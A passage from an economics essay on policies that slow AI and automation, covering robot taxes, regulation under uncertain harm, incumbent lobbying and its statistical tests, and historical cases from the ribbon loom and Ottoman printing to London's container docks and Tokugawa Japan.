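Taxes can make the problem worse, because a firm compares the machine's cost with the worker's full cost, including payroll tax, even though that tax is revenue for the country rather than a use of its resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that modest tax reforms could raise American employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and that if better reforms aren't possible, an additional tax on automation would improve efficiency. Their reason concerns marginal tasks, which firms only just find worth automating. A tax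 of a few per cent discourages firms from automating those tasks but still lets them adopt the eight-euro machine, while a ban prevents both. A government that bans a 19-euro machine because it saves so little may also keep the ban after the price has fallen to eight euros.

### Newer models, stronger assumptions

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a reason for firms to automate too much even when they foresee the consequences. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because displaced workers also spend less at other firms. Each firm therefore has an incentive to automate more than the firms would collectively prefer. The baseline model assumes that wages never adjust and that owners do not spend their extra profits, although extensions relax both assumptions. The argument should also be weaker for an exporting country, because its firms sell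 to people abroad whose jobs they have not cut.

In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms choose an automation level of about 0.53, while the government prefers zero, a far more drastic result than a 5% tax. This result follows from the particular weights in the government's objective and from assumptions that automation wears out capital faster and changes the mix of skills among workers.

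By contrast, Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero in their baseline. They study the steady state, after the economy has finished adjusting, so their result is compatible with a temporary tax. The best tax in Beraja and Zorzi and in Rebelo and colleagues also ends at zero.

### Waiting to find out about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is built around the chance that a technology turns out to be dangerous, which none of the models above includes. In its model, every sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years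 on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

A sector should switch when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the yearly chance of getting stuck is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. For the safest sector, getting stuck causes damage that permanently cancels its whole output, a loss worth 50 years of output at the assumed interest and growth rates. The expected loss is 0.5% of that, or a quarter of a year's output, so even the safest sector should wait until the new technology raises its output by 25%.

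That threshold falls with time, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The probability of a disaster drops from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it then gains 0.6 points a year, their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it gains 1.8 points a year, full adoption takes almost 60. Adoption of the faster-improving technology takes longer because its capacity for damage grows along with its output, and because most of its benefits are so far in the future that a few years' delay hardly matters.

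The size of the initial gain matters. Some experiments Yıldırım cites already find gains above 25%, though on single tasks rather than in whole sectors. If a technology starts 25% ahead and gains 0.6 points a year, the same formula implies that the safest sectors adopt it at once, while full adoption still takes about 34 years. This supports strict rules for dangerous uses and very little delay for low-risk ones such as bookkeeping. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach, a regulatory sandbox in which low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt and high-risk ones wait until a set date. When the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

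These models also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans (2024) disputes this. Some harms, such as how many workers AI will replace, are hard to judge without real use, so a country that waits may not learn about them. According to Economic Policy's summary of his paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, slowing adoption then makes no sense if the country can reverse adoption later. Gans concedes that irreversible adoption is different. The dispute is therefore partly about whether adoption can be reversed in practice. For example, a hospital that cancels its AI software subscription cannot quickly hire radiologists if nobody has trained them.

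Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no other countries, and adding them would strengthen the case for waiting in one way and weaken it in another. If using AI reveals its harms, a cautious country can learn from its rivals' mistakes, which makes waiting more attractive than it would be for the world as a whole. But a cyberattack built with AI abroad can hit a country that has banned AI at home, so waiting gives less protection from that kind of disaster.

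### Paying people instead of slowing down

In the ten-worker example, compensation beat a ban. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that to match what their automation tax does for displaced workers, the government would have to give each of them about $19,000 on average, or three to four months of average pay. That comes to roughly $1.1 trillion for the American workforce of 1980. The existing federal programme for workers displaced by trade had a budget of $551 million in 2022, worth about $28 billion if it continued indefinitely.

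The comparison shows how unlikely full compensation is, but it makes the tax look better than it is. Most of the $1.1 trillion would move from some Americans to others, whereas nobody receives the output lost when firms automate later. A World Economic Forum article (2017) defends robot taxes on the political grounds that progressive income taxes and a basic income lack the public support they would need to last. In the model that Atolia, Holland and Kreamer present in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, a majority votes to tax capital more heavily than labour and to spend the money on a partial basic income, so workers can prefer a share of the proceeds to slower automation.

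A robot tax is a poor way to raise that money. Furgasė and Miceikienė (2025) find that it slows growth, especially once automation is far advanced, and brings in too little to pay for lower taxes on labour. Korinek (2026), in *Future tax policy*, recommends distinguishing between AI services sold to final consumers and AI that firms use as productive capital, so that a tax can fall on the former without discouraging investment. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic.)

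Compensation is harder if some of the winners live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the ordinary return on robots from the profits on AI's intellectual property, which foreigners hold and can move. If three of the nine winners in the example lived abroad, the other six would each have to give up five to restore the tenth worker to 100, but they gained only four each, so residents as a group would be worse off. Slowing adoption would then look better than it does when every winner pays tax at home.

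### When production can move

Bogenschneider breaks the usual objection to robot taxes into two premises: robots are more efficient than people, and capital always moves to places that tax it less. The second premise is too broad. A car maker can put its next robots in another country, but a robot that cleans hospital floors has to be where the hospital is.

Closed-economy models leave out the main danger with automation that can move, which is that it will go abroad. Kato and Loebbing (2023), in *Tax Competition for Automation Capital*, include this danger by modelling two governments that compete for capital that can cross borders and, in one sector, fully replace labour. A government that taxes automation when the other does not risks losing the machines and their output, while its workers still face competition from both. It might need the other government to impose a similar tax.

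The welfare gains in the closed-economy models are small enough that such losses could cancel them. A permanent 0.2% fall in everyone's consumption would erase the benefit that Beraja and Zorzi or Rebelo and colleagues found. The American terms-of-trade loss that Krugman considered minor was about 1.4%. A modest automation tax would cause only a fraction of that loss, but one-seventh of it would be enough to offset the gains.

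Some workers can still gain from slower adoption when a country trades. In Auray, Devereux and Eyquem's model (*Tariffs, Automation, and Business Dynamism*, 2026), a permanent tariff makes automation less attractive and shifts production towards routine labour. This benefits routine workers and puts downward pressure on non-routine workers' wages, while each firm produces less and trade shrinks. Whether the country as a whole gains depends partly on who receives the tariff revenue. A routine worker could reasonably support the tariff even if it lowered national income.

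### Ending a temporary restriction

Nearly all the benefit in the two closed models of automation comes from a tax that expires on schedule. Rebelo and colleagues acknowledge that the government in their model would be tempted to break its promise. It announces that future routine workers will get little help, so that young people train for something else. Thirty years later, some have chosen routine work anyway and can no longer switch, and the government would like to help them with another robot tax. If young people expect this, fewer of them will train for other work.

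Their figures illustrate the temptation. A plan drawn up in 1988 sets the robot tax at zero from 2018, but one drawn up in 2018 starts at 5.1%. Part of the difference arises because nobody followed the 1988 plan, so more people were in routine jobs in 2018 than there would have been under it.

A government that waits for evidence about harm would face a similar problem. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox opens once a technology has gone long enough without a disaster, but AI developers release new systems every few months. If each one counts as a new technology, the waiting period might never end. Where firms learn mainly by doing, even a restriction that ends on time can leave a country unable to catch up, as happened with Home's bookkeepers.

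## Protected incumbents: models and two centuries of data

The governments in those models slow automation for the good of their people and stop when slowing it no longer helps. Real governments also face pressure from incumbents, and a rule that benefits bookkeepers or taxi owners can cost everyone else more than those groups gain.

Suppose new software would save each of a million households €20 a year on bookkeeping and cost each of 2,000 bookkeepers €5,000 a year. Households would gain €20 million a year and bookkeepers would lose €10 million, leaving the country €10 million a year richer. But hardly any household would write to a minister about €20, while each bookkeeper could sensibly spend €500 on a campaign against the software, raising €1 million in total. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of national decline on this imbalance in the 1980s.

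### What a protected group can cost

Economists long thought that monopolies did little damage to national income. If a seller raises its price 20% above cost and customers buy 20% less, the country loses only the benefit of the missing purchases, worth about 2% of the industry's original sales. The extra that customers pay on their remaining purchases goes to the seller.

Earlier studies of monopoly had found losses of a few per cent at most. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) looks for a larger loss in how an industry makes its goods. In each industry of its model, a coalition of workers or other suppliers is the only seller of its services to firms that use a particular production process. The coalition protects its income by blocking better processes and using the old one inefficiently. If a job takes three hours when it could take one, two-thirds of the labour is wasted,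 and nobody receives the lost output as income. The paper calculates that abolishing these arrangements could raise output roughly threefold with the same inputs.

A factor of three is a rough upper limit on what restrictions on AI could do, because it requires a coalition in every industry. It is also much too small to explain world poverty. Average income in Chad or Niger around 2000 was less than a thirtieth of the American level, so tripling it would still have left it below a tenth.

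Monopolies can also be slow to adopt new technology without lobbying against it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Creative Disruption* describes a model by Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz in which a firm temporarily loses sales while it switches to a new process. A monopolist earning €10 on each sale loses ten times as much per lost sale as a competitor earning €1, so it has more reason to delay the switch. Repealing a restriction on AI may therefore do little to speed adoption in an industry where firms still face no competition.

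### Rulers who fear losing power

If the bookkeepers are strong enough to block the software, they should also be able to allow it and demand a share of the gains. A levy of €12 per household would leave each household €8 and each bookkeeper €1,000 better off. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that powerful groups block a new technique instead because it can take away the political power they would need to collect their share.

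In their model, the ruler also owns the old industry. Suppose the ruler collects 100 in general taxes and earns 20 from the old industry. A rival's better technique would destroy that industry but add 30 in tax. A ruler who is sure to stay in power will let the rival in, since 130 is more than 120. Now suppose the ruler has a 90% chance of staying in power after blocking the technique and only a 60% chance after allowing it. Blocking is worth 0.9 × 100 + 20, or 110, because the ruler keeps the industry even after losing office. Allowing it is worth 0.6 × 130, or 78. The ruler will block the technique unless doing so costs more than 32.

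Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread so unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, but the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and Russia only 501 km. Landowners in all four stood to lose economically from industrialisation. In Britain they expected the House of Lords to protect them, and in Germany they later won tariffs through an alliance with industrialists. The Russian and Habsburg rulers feared that industry would bring revolution. Russia changed course only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable its backwardness had made it.

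Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of why the elites behaved differently speculative, and raw track lengths don't adjust for how much poorer Russia was. But the problem they identify also affects democracies that try to compensate incumbents. Bookkeepers who give up a ban in return for payments from a levy must trust every later parliament to keep paying them. Without that trust, they may prefer the ban even though the levy is worth more.

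They also doubt that economic losers alone can stop many new technologies. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who broke machines, failed to keep mechanisation out of Britain. A group without political power can rarely block a technology for good, though it may delay one.

### Competition from outside

Trade makes a ban less useful to the people it protects. Suppose 100 weavers make 100 bolts of cloth and sell them at €10 each. A new loom lets each weaver make two bolts and halves the price to €5. If customers buy 120 bolts, the town needs only 60 weavers, and the other 40 have good reason to fight the loom. If customers buy 300 bolts, the town needs 150 weavers, and they may welcome it.

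In *Market Size, Trade, and the Resistance to the Adoption of Better Technology*, Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente argue that larger markets make the second outcome more likely. In their model, demand responds more strongly to price as the population grows, so a cheaper technique brings in more revenue and meets less resistance.

In 1995, Holmes and Schmitz modelled how trade between regions affects resistance to new technology. If the weavers' town is closed to outside cloth, a ban on the loom preserves their income. Once a neighbouring town can sell its cloth there at €5, the weavers lose their customers whether or not they keep the ban, so they have less reason to spend money defending it.

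Desmet and Parente, with the historian Avner Greif, later applied this reasoning to craft guilds. A guild's authority usually ended at the edge of its city or district, so it could not stop a rival city from adopting a machine. Their model links the timing of industrialisation to how strongly guild jurisdictions competed, and they use it to explain why England industrialised long before China. Market size alone would have favoured China. But the two countries differed in many other ways, and a model that reproduces both dates doesn't rule out those differences as causes.

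Protection can also create monopolies. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, high tariffs gave firms in some industries an incentive to collude and workers an incentive to form industry-wide unions. The resulting monopolies caused large losses. In *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*, a column on this research, Parente calls trade "great for getting rid of these vested interests".

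This suggests that restrictions on AI should be hard to sustain in exporting industries. Bookkeepers who lose foreign clients to faster rivals will probably start asking for the software. Notaries and local doctors face much less foreign competition, so restrictions in their work could last for decades without an obvious loss of business. The country would then forgo cheaper services, but its export prices wouldn't fall as they did for Home in case B. Incumbents can also ask for an import barrier along with the ban, which would remove the pressure to lift the ban.

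### Testing for lobbies

The argument so far rests on theory and a few historical examples. Comin and Hobijn (2005) ran the main statistical test in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, which followed 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries from 1788 to 2001. No record of lobbying covers those two centuries, so they had to infer it from where technologies spread slowly.

They start with a choice facing the makers of an older technology. Lobbying can buy them only a delay, so they will pay lawmakers at most the profit from the extra time. Lawmakers will accept if the payment covers the trouble of passing the rule and the risk of losing office over it:

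*profit from the delay ≥ cost of passing the rule + expected loss from being voted out*

Incumbents gain nothing from winning a rule against a new technology if it is so much better that customers will switch anyway. Institutions that make lobbying easy should therefore slow the adoption of a technology with a close predecessor, but have no effect on one that is far better than what came before. A country that adopts everything slowly because it is poor or badly run should be slow to adopt both kinds.

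Comin and Hobijn illustrate this with railways. Imperial China was autocratic and carried freight on rivers and canals. Boat owners and officials who profited from the canal trade opposed the railways, and the authorities refused permits or forced builders to use domestic parts. By the end of the century China had 829 km of track. Spain, which was also autocratic for part of the period but had almost no navigable rivers, had 13 times as much. Belgium, a democracy, had many canals but still built railways quickly. China's poverty and its conflicts with foreign powers could also explain much of the gap. China also isn't among the 23 countries in the statistical test.

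The second example is closer to modern regulation. In December 1931, shortly before the military took control of Japan's government, older cotton-spinning firms got the state to bring their industry under a law that allowed limits on each firm's output. From late 1935, newly installed spindles faced deeper cuts than old ones, which punished firms for modernising. Under military rule, domestic telephone makers won limits on foreign investment, and Japan, which had just caught up with France in telephones per person, fell behind again until 1960. Military spending and the Second World War must account for some of that delay.

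#### Sorting the technologies

The test depends on deciding which technologies had a close predecessor, which is easy in some cases. The older crucible method took about two weeks to turn 50 pounds of iron into steel, whereas Bessemer's converter made five tons in half an hour. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Comin and Hobijn classify both as having no close predecessor. The telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph, and steamships were just 20% faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so both count as having one. Railway freight had a close predecessor only in countries with canals.

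Other cases are less convincing. Comin and Hobijn count industrial robots as far superior to manual work because they raised productivity up to fourfold. But they count aeroplanes as close to their predecessors, even though aeroplanes were four or five times as fast as trains. They point out that robots also made new tasks possible, but aeroplanes did too.

In a second version of the test, a technology counts as having a predecessor only if producing that predecessor required large fixed costs, as railways and telegraph networks did. A few big producers find it easier to organise a lobby than many small ones. This version moves radio, television and a newer type of cotton spindle into the group without a predecessor.

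They then estimate an equation of this form:

*use of a technology = its usual path over time + effect of income, schooling and electricity + effect of institutions + extra effect of institutions if the technology has a close predecessor*

The last term provides the test, for which Comin and Hobijn look at four institutions. Lobbying should be harder in countries with effective courts and more democracy, measured on a ten-point scale, and easier under military rule or a legislature that can act without answering to anyone else.

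#### What they found

The table shows the four extra effects for technologies with a close predecessor, and all have the predicted sign. The estimates use institutions measured five years earlier, which makes it less likely that a technology's spread caused the political change. An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Institution | Basic estimate | Allowing errors to persist over time | Letting income, schooling and electricity matter differently for the two groups | Using only changes within countries |
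|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05* |
| Military rule | −1.19 | −0.45 | −1.13 | −0.49* |
| Free-acting legislature, per step | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.36 |
| Effective courts, per point | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02* | not estimable |

Fourteen of the 20 technology measures are in logarithms. For these, the basic estimate means that military rule cuts the use of a technology with a close predecessor by about 70%, while five more points on the democracy scale nearly double it, both relative to the effect on other technologies. The results hold after controlling for a country's area and population, and they are similar with the second classification.

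A legislature that is free to act slows the adoption of technologies when there are incumbents to protect. This finding is the best evidence against the objection that well-governed countries simply adopt faster, because people usually count a strong legislature as good government. It is also the only result in the first classification that holds when Comin and Hobijn compare each country only with itself at other times.

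The other three are weaker. Military regimes make up only about 2% of the observations. The court measure dates from 1980 to 1983, so it doesn't measure how well courts worked when the telephone arrived. The estimated effect of military rule also falls by more than half once Comin and Hobijn allow for errors that persist over time, although they describe the estimates as declining only a little.

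The theory predicts that democracy should not affect the use of technologies without a predecessor, but in the second classification each extra point of democracy lowers it by 0.10. The effect is 0.12 higher for technologies with a predecessor, such as the telephone. That makes the total effect on those just 0.02, so democracies adopt them hardly any faster than other countries do. Most of the 0.12 difference comes from democracies' slower adoption of technologies without a predecessor, such as the telegraph, and lobbying cannot explain that.

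This also makes the headline estimate look too large. Comin and Hobijn attribute to lobbies about half of the variation in the use of technologies that had a predecessor. Yet all the explanatory variables in their equation, including income and schooling, account for only about a quarter of the variation across the two groups combined. The extra effects can add up to more than that because other terms partly cancel them, as they do with democracy. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much faster technology would spread if the lobbying stopped.

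Household demand could also explain the results, without any lobbying. Many of the technologies with a close predecessor are things that households buy, such as telephones, cars and air travel. If democracies have larger middle classes, they would buy more of these at the same average income. Moving radio and television into the other group barely changes the results, which is some evidence against this explanation, but Comin and Hobijn don't control for inequality.

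For AI, the biggest gap is that the sample contains only one labour-saving technology, the industrial robot, which is in the group where lobbying supposedly makes no difference. The test mostly captures producers who fear a competing product, such as railway companies facing lorries, so it provides little evidence about workers or professions who fear replacement. AI's place in the classification is also uncertain. Mobile phone users reported a 34% productivity gain over fixed phones, within the 14% to 55% range that Yıldırım takes from experiments with AI. On that measure, AI has a close predecessor and its incumbents have something to gain from lobbying, but if AI's gains were much larger, their resistance would be futile.

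### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

The 23 countries Comin and Hobijn studied are all rich today. To learn how slow adoption affects incomes across the world, researchers also need to study poor countries and to separate a technology's arrival from its use.

Older studies measured the share of firms that had adopted a technology, which typically rises along an S-shaped curve. But Comin and Mestieri (2013) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that this measure counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. They prefer measures such as card payments per person, which reflect both how many people have a card and how often they use it.

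One way to compare countries on such measures is to find the year when the United States last had the same level of use. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Across ten technologies, these lags are often about as long as the same countries' lags in income, and countries that trail in one technology tend to trail in the others.

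A country's usage can lag because it got the technology late, or because it got it early but used it little. The shape of the diffusion curve helps to separate these causes. A country that follows the American path 20 years later has a curve shifted to the right, while one that starts at the same time but uses half as much per person has a curve shifted down. Comin and Hobijn applied this idea to 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

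*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, examines why incomes still diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Over those 180 years, Western incomes grew about 0.74 percentage points a year faster, a difference close to the lower of Lagarde's two scenarios for AI.

Comin and Mestieri find that poor countries' lag behind rich ones in getting new technologies has shrunk, while the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has grown. Late arrival explains much of the income divergence between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. In a 2013 version of their paper, they attributed 80% of the divergence since 1820 to these two changes.

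This makes catching up look harder for latecomers than the speed of ChatGPT's spread did, because getting the tools early has not been enough. If the pattern holds for AI, a short ban that ends completely might do less damage than permanent rules that let firms buy the software but stop them from reorganising around it. The diffusion data can't show whether that is true, because they don't distinguish low use caused by rules from low use with other causes.

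Poverty is the most obvious other cause of low technology use, because people with little money buy fewer telephones and less electricity. Low use then reduces income in turn. Comin and Mestieri's model calculates how differences in technology affect income, but it doesn't establish what caused those differences. Attributing the 80% to government policy would wrongly include the effects of poor schools, bad roads and colonial rule.

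An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that education, type of government, openness to trade and adoption of earlier technologies were the most important influences on how fast a country adopts new ones. The influence of earlier adoption complicates their later work on lobbies. An established technology creates incumbents who may resist its successor, but it also leaves a country with engineers, suppliers and customers who can use the successor sooner. A country that restricts today's AI would have fewer AI incumbents to protect when the next version arrives, but also fewer people who know how to use it.

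## Case histories of resisted technologies

Comin and Hobijn could only infer lobbying, but petitions, decrees and strikes in some episodes show directly who resisted a technique and who took over the trade. Three of the best-known episodes concern a loom, the printing press and the shipping container. Two others complicate the argument. Japan closed itself off for two centuries and later caught up, and northern France industrialised faster while a blockade kept British goods out.

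### The ribbon loom and the machine-breakers

The ribbon loom, which spread from the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, made up to 16 ribbons at once, while an ordinary loom made one. Guild weavers in many towns asked their rulers to keep it out. Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 extended the ban to the whole Holy Roman Empire. The emperor renewed the edict in 1719, presumably because people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

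Basel, by contrast, compromised over the ribbon loom. Emanuel Hoffmann, a local weaver, secretly brought one from Holland in 1667, and three years later the city's ribbon weavers asked the council to ban it. The council kept craftsmen inside the walls on the old looms but let merchants put the new ones in rural weavers' cottages. According to the regional history site Tafeljura (2024), silk merchants won this arrangement against the guilds with the help of long-established Basel families. The Historisches Museum Basel credits the loom with finally giving the city's ribbon makers an edge over their French competitors, and Basel went on to lead the European market.

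The towns that kept the ban fell behind in one luxury trade, and even that may have been partly due to other causes. Protestant refugees from France and the Netherlands had brought silk skills and trading contacts to Basel before the loom arrived, and the merchants could hire cheap labour in the countryside. Many German towns were still recovering from the Thirty Years War.

London's weavers tried to stop the use of ribbon looms by force, as Cologne's had done by law. In four days of riots in August 1675, they destroyed at least 85 looms belonging to 24 owners, according to an account quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. English governments had sometimes sided with workers against machines, but by the late eighteenth century they firmly supported the owners. The economic historians Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), and Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology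 Trap* (2019), both consider this support important to Britain's early industrialisation.

Parliament made wrecking a mill a capital crime in 1769. Ten years later, after crowds had attacked cotton machinery in Lancashire, magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying the machines would merely move them to another country and damage British trade. Yıldırım and Draghi now make the same argument about AI. When the Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Frey argues that it did so because manufacturers and merchants had gained political influence, and because competition between states had made falling behind other countries look more dangerous than unrest at home.

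The German states mechanised later. The first German textile factory opened near Düsseldorf in 1784, decades after England's first cotton mill, according to *The Cloth Maker (1698)* from German History in Documents and Images. But English employers also paid high wages and had cheap coal, so a machine that saved labour and burned fuel could be profitable in Lancashire but lose money in Saxony. Guild rules might have made little difference where factories would have been unprofitable anyway. Mokyr and Frey show that the British state removed an obstacle, but this doesn't establish that the same obstacle held other countries back.

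Britain's choice also had victims. According to estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen, which Frey uses, output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only about 12%. The country became richer, but many of the people who broke machines were right about their own prospects.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Gutenberg's press was working in Mainz by about 1450, but no one in Istanbul printed a book in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until 1729. In the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script on pain of death in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

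Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, offer a reason why a sultan would give up a useful technology. Religious scholars helped him collect taxes by persuading people that his rule was legitimate, and much of their authority came from controlling teaching, which was mostly done face to face. Printed books would let people learn without them. Suppose the economy produces a taxable surplus of 100 and the sultan collects 30% of it. If printing raises the surplus to 110 but weakens the scholars so much that he can collect only 25%, his revenue falls from 30 to 27.5. He is better off without the press, although his subjects as a whole are poorer.

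Firearms, by contrast, raised the sultan's revenue and strengthened the soldiers who helped him collect it, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. The theory also explains why a ruler might block only some uses of a technology. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenians opened a press in 1567. Neither group's printing threatened the Muslim scholars. Kings in western Europe had already come to depend less on the Church when printing arrived, so they had less to lose. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press by only 20 years.

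The main difficulty is that no copy of either ban has survived. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to early modern Europe. The first person known to have published it was André Thevet, a French friar, in 1584, almost a century after the supposed first decree. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post he later updated with Schwartz's findings, quotes Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian soldier and printer who knew the empire well. Marsigli wrote that the Turks had not banned printing but did without it to protect their copyists' livelihoods.

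Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but argue that some severe restriction must have existed. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree permitting İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Hungary, to print in Arabic script, with the technique to be "unveiled like a bride". Pearse also concludes that there was a ban in practice. However, the permission may not be evidence of a ban, because a new business might ask for a sultan's approval simply to gain prestige and protection. A Christian deacon had already printed a psalter in Arabic script in Aleppo in 1706, so any restriction either didn't cover the whole empire or didn't apply to Christian books.

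The period after 1727 provides better evidence. If a ban had been holding back strong demand for printed books, printing should have increased sharply once it was lifted. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Istanbul's presses produced 24 books by 1800, in about 13,000 copies, or fewer than 200 a year. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies by 1500. The sultan's permission excluded theology, religious law and commentary on the Koran, for which demand was probably greatest, so this wasn't a fair test of demand. Even so, the permitted subjects included dictionaries, history, medicine and geography, and hardly anyone followed Müteferrika into the business.

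Low demand has several possible causes. One is low literacy. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that only 2% or 3% of Ottoman subjects could read as late as 1800, compared with 10% to 30% of western Europeans in the sixteenth century. But Ayalon points out that most Europeans were also poor and illiterate when printing took off in Europe. Hand copying may also have worked well enough. *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, by Shafir, describes cheap hand-copied pamphlets that circulated from Damascus to Sarajevo in the seventeenth century, debating questions such as whether Muslims could smoke tobacco. In Comin and Hobijn's terms, printing had a close predecessor in places where paper was plentiful and many people copied texts.

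The case that copyists and religious scholars blocked printing is also weaker than it once seemed. Marsigli reported 80,000 copyists in Istanbul, which would have been about one man in three, and Ayalon dismisses this as implausible. Two chief judges revived Müteferrika's press after his death, and Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that religious scholars edited books for the later state press while calligraphers worked on how the books looked. Some had no doubt opposed printing earlier, but they evidently found ways to earn a living from it.

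It is hard to say how much poorer the lack of printing made the empire. Coşgel and colleagues cite research that associates book production with later economic growth in Europe. But skilled and unskilled workers in Istanbul already earned less than those in north-western Europe at the start of the sixteenth century, when printing had barely had time to affect wages. The lack of printing may have widened a gap that already existed.

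### London's docks and the container

British dockers had good reasons to distrust their employers. For generations, foremen had hired men by the half-day from a crowd at the dock gates. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 reserved dock work in most ports for registered men and gave the unions half the seats on the boards that controlled hiring and dismissal. But by 1961 only 16,500 of Britain's 70,000 registered dockers had weekly contracts.

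The shipping container threatened most of the dockers' work. Gangs of them had carried sacks and crates into a ship's hold, but now a crane could lift in a sealed steel box packed at a factory. Sphere's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2017) reports that, in today's money, shipping a tonne of goods cost about $420 in 1954 and costs $50 or less now. The magazine belongs to the owner of the port of Felixstowe, and better ships account for some of the fall, but the saving was undoubtedly enormous. The automated cranes that dockers resist today may save much less.

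The Port of London Authority built container berths at Tilbury, about 25 miles downriver from the city. In January 1968 the main dockers' union refused to work most of the berths without a wider agreement on pay and jobs, and the boycott lasted until 1970. A British shipping group had planned to run its Australian container service from Tilbury but had to start it from the Continent.

Felixstowe, a small Suffolk port outside the Dock Labour Scheme, opened a container terminal in 1967 and soon became London's main domestic rival. Rotterdam also invested heavily in container berths.

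| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Registered dockers in Britain | 70,000 (1961) | about 9,400 (1989) |
| Loaded containers through Felixstowe | about 18,000 (1968) | about 138,000 (1974) |
| All cargo through Rotterdam | 83 million tonnes (1960) | 226 million tonnes (1970) |
| All cargo through the Port of London | over 60 million tonnes (1964) | about 50 million tonnes (early 2020s) |

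Cargo totals are an imperfect measure of how containers affected the two ports. Most of Rotterdam's growth in the 1960s was oil, which had nothing to do with containers or dockers' unions. London's total has fallen only modestly because it includes Tilbury and the other terminals down the Thames. But nearer the city, the East India Docks closed in 1967, and the Royal Docks, the last of the old upriver docks, closed to general cargo in 1981.

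London's upriver docks would probably have closed even with a friendlier union, because of their location. LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017) explains that container ships needed deep water and good road and rail links, which many older ports lacked. The upriver docks lay behind locks, in crowded streets, far up a tidal river. In San Francisco, the dockers' union agreed in 1960 to accept machinery in return for guarantees on pay and pensions, yet the container trade still moved across the bay to Oakland, which had more space.

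Tilbury is a better test of the union's influence, because it had room for containers and deeper water. The boycott kept berths idle there while Felixstowe was winning its first customers. It is uncertain how much of Felixstowe's later success came from that head start. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Felixstowe Docks* notes that the port has some of the deepest water in any European port, so it can take the largest ships. The National Maritime Museum's archive record *Port of Felixstowe, Suffolk, 1993* puts the port's share of Britain's container cargo at 35%. It links the port's development to the government's decision to abandon a planned deep-water harbour at Maplin Sands in the Thames estuary. That decision came in 1974, seven years after Felixstowe's terminal opened, so it can explain only the later growth.

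Britain as a whole lost less than London's losses suggest. When a ship moved from Tilbury to Felixstowe, Britain kept the port traffic and some of the jobs. It lost when cargo went through Rotterdam and importers paid for a second crossing, or when employers kept paying men they no longer needed. The dockers' resistance didn't save their jobs. The number of registered dockers fell by almost nine-tenths before the government abolished the registration scheme in 1989.

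### Japan's isolation and its late start

Tokugawa Japan's restrictions went much further than a ban on one machine. From the 1630s, the shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, stopped them building large ocean-going ships and expelled the Portuguese. They confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki, where Chinese merchants also traded under tight control. The policy served the government more than any industry, since the shoguns wanted to keep out Christianity and prevent regional lords from growing rich and well armed through foreign trade.

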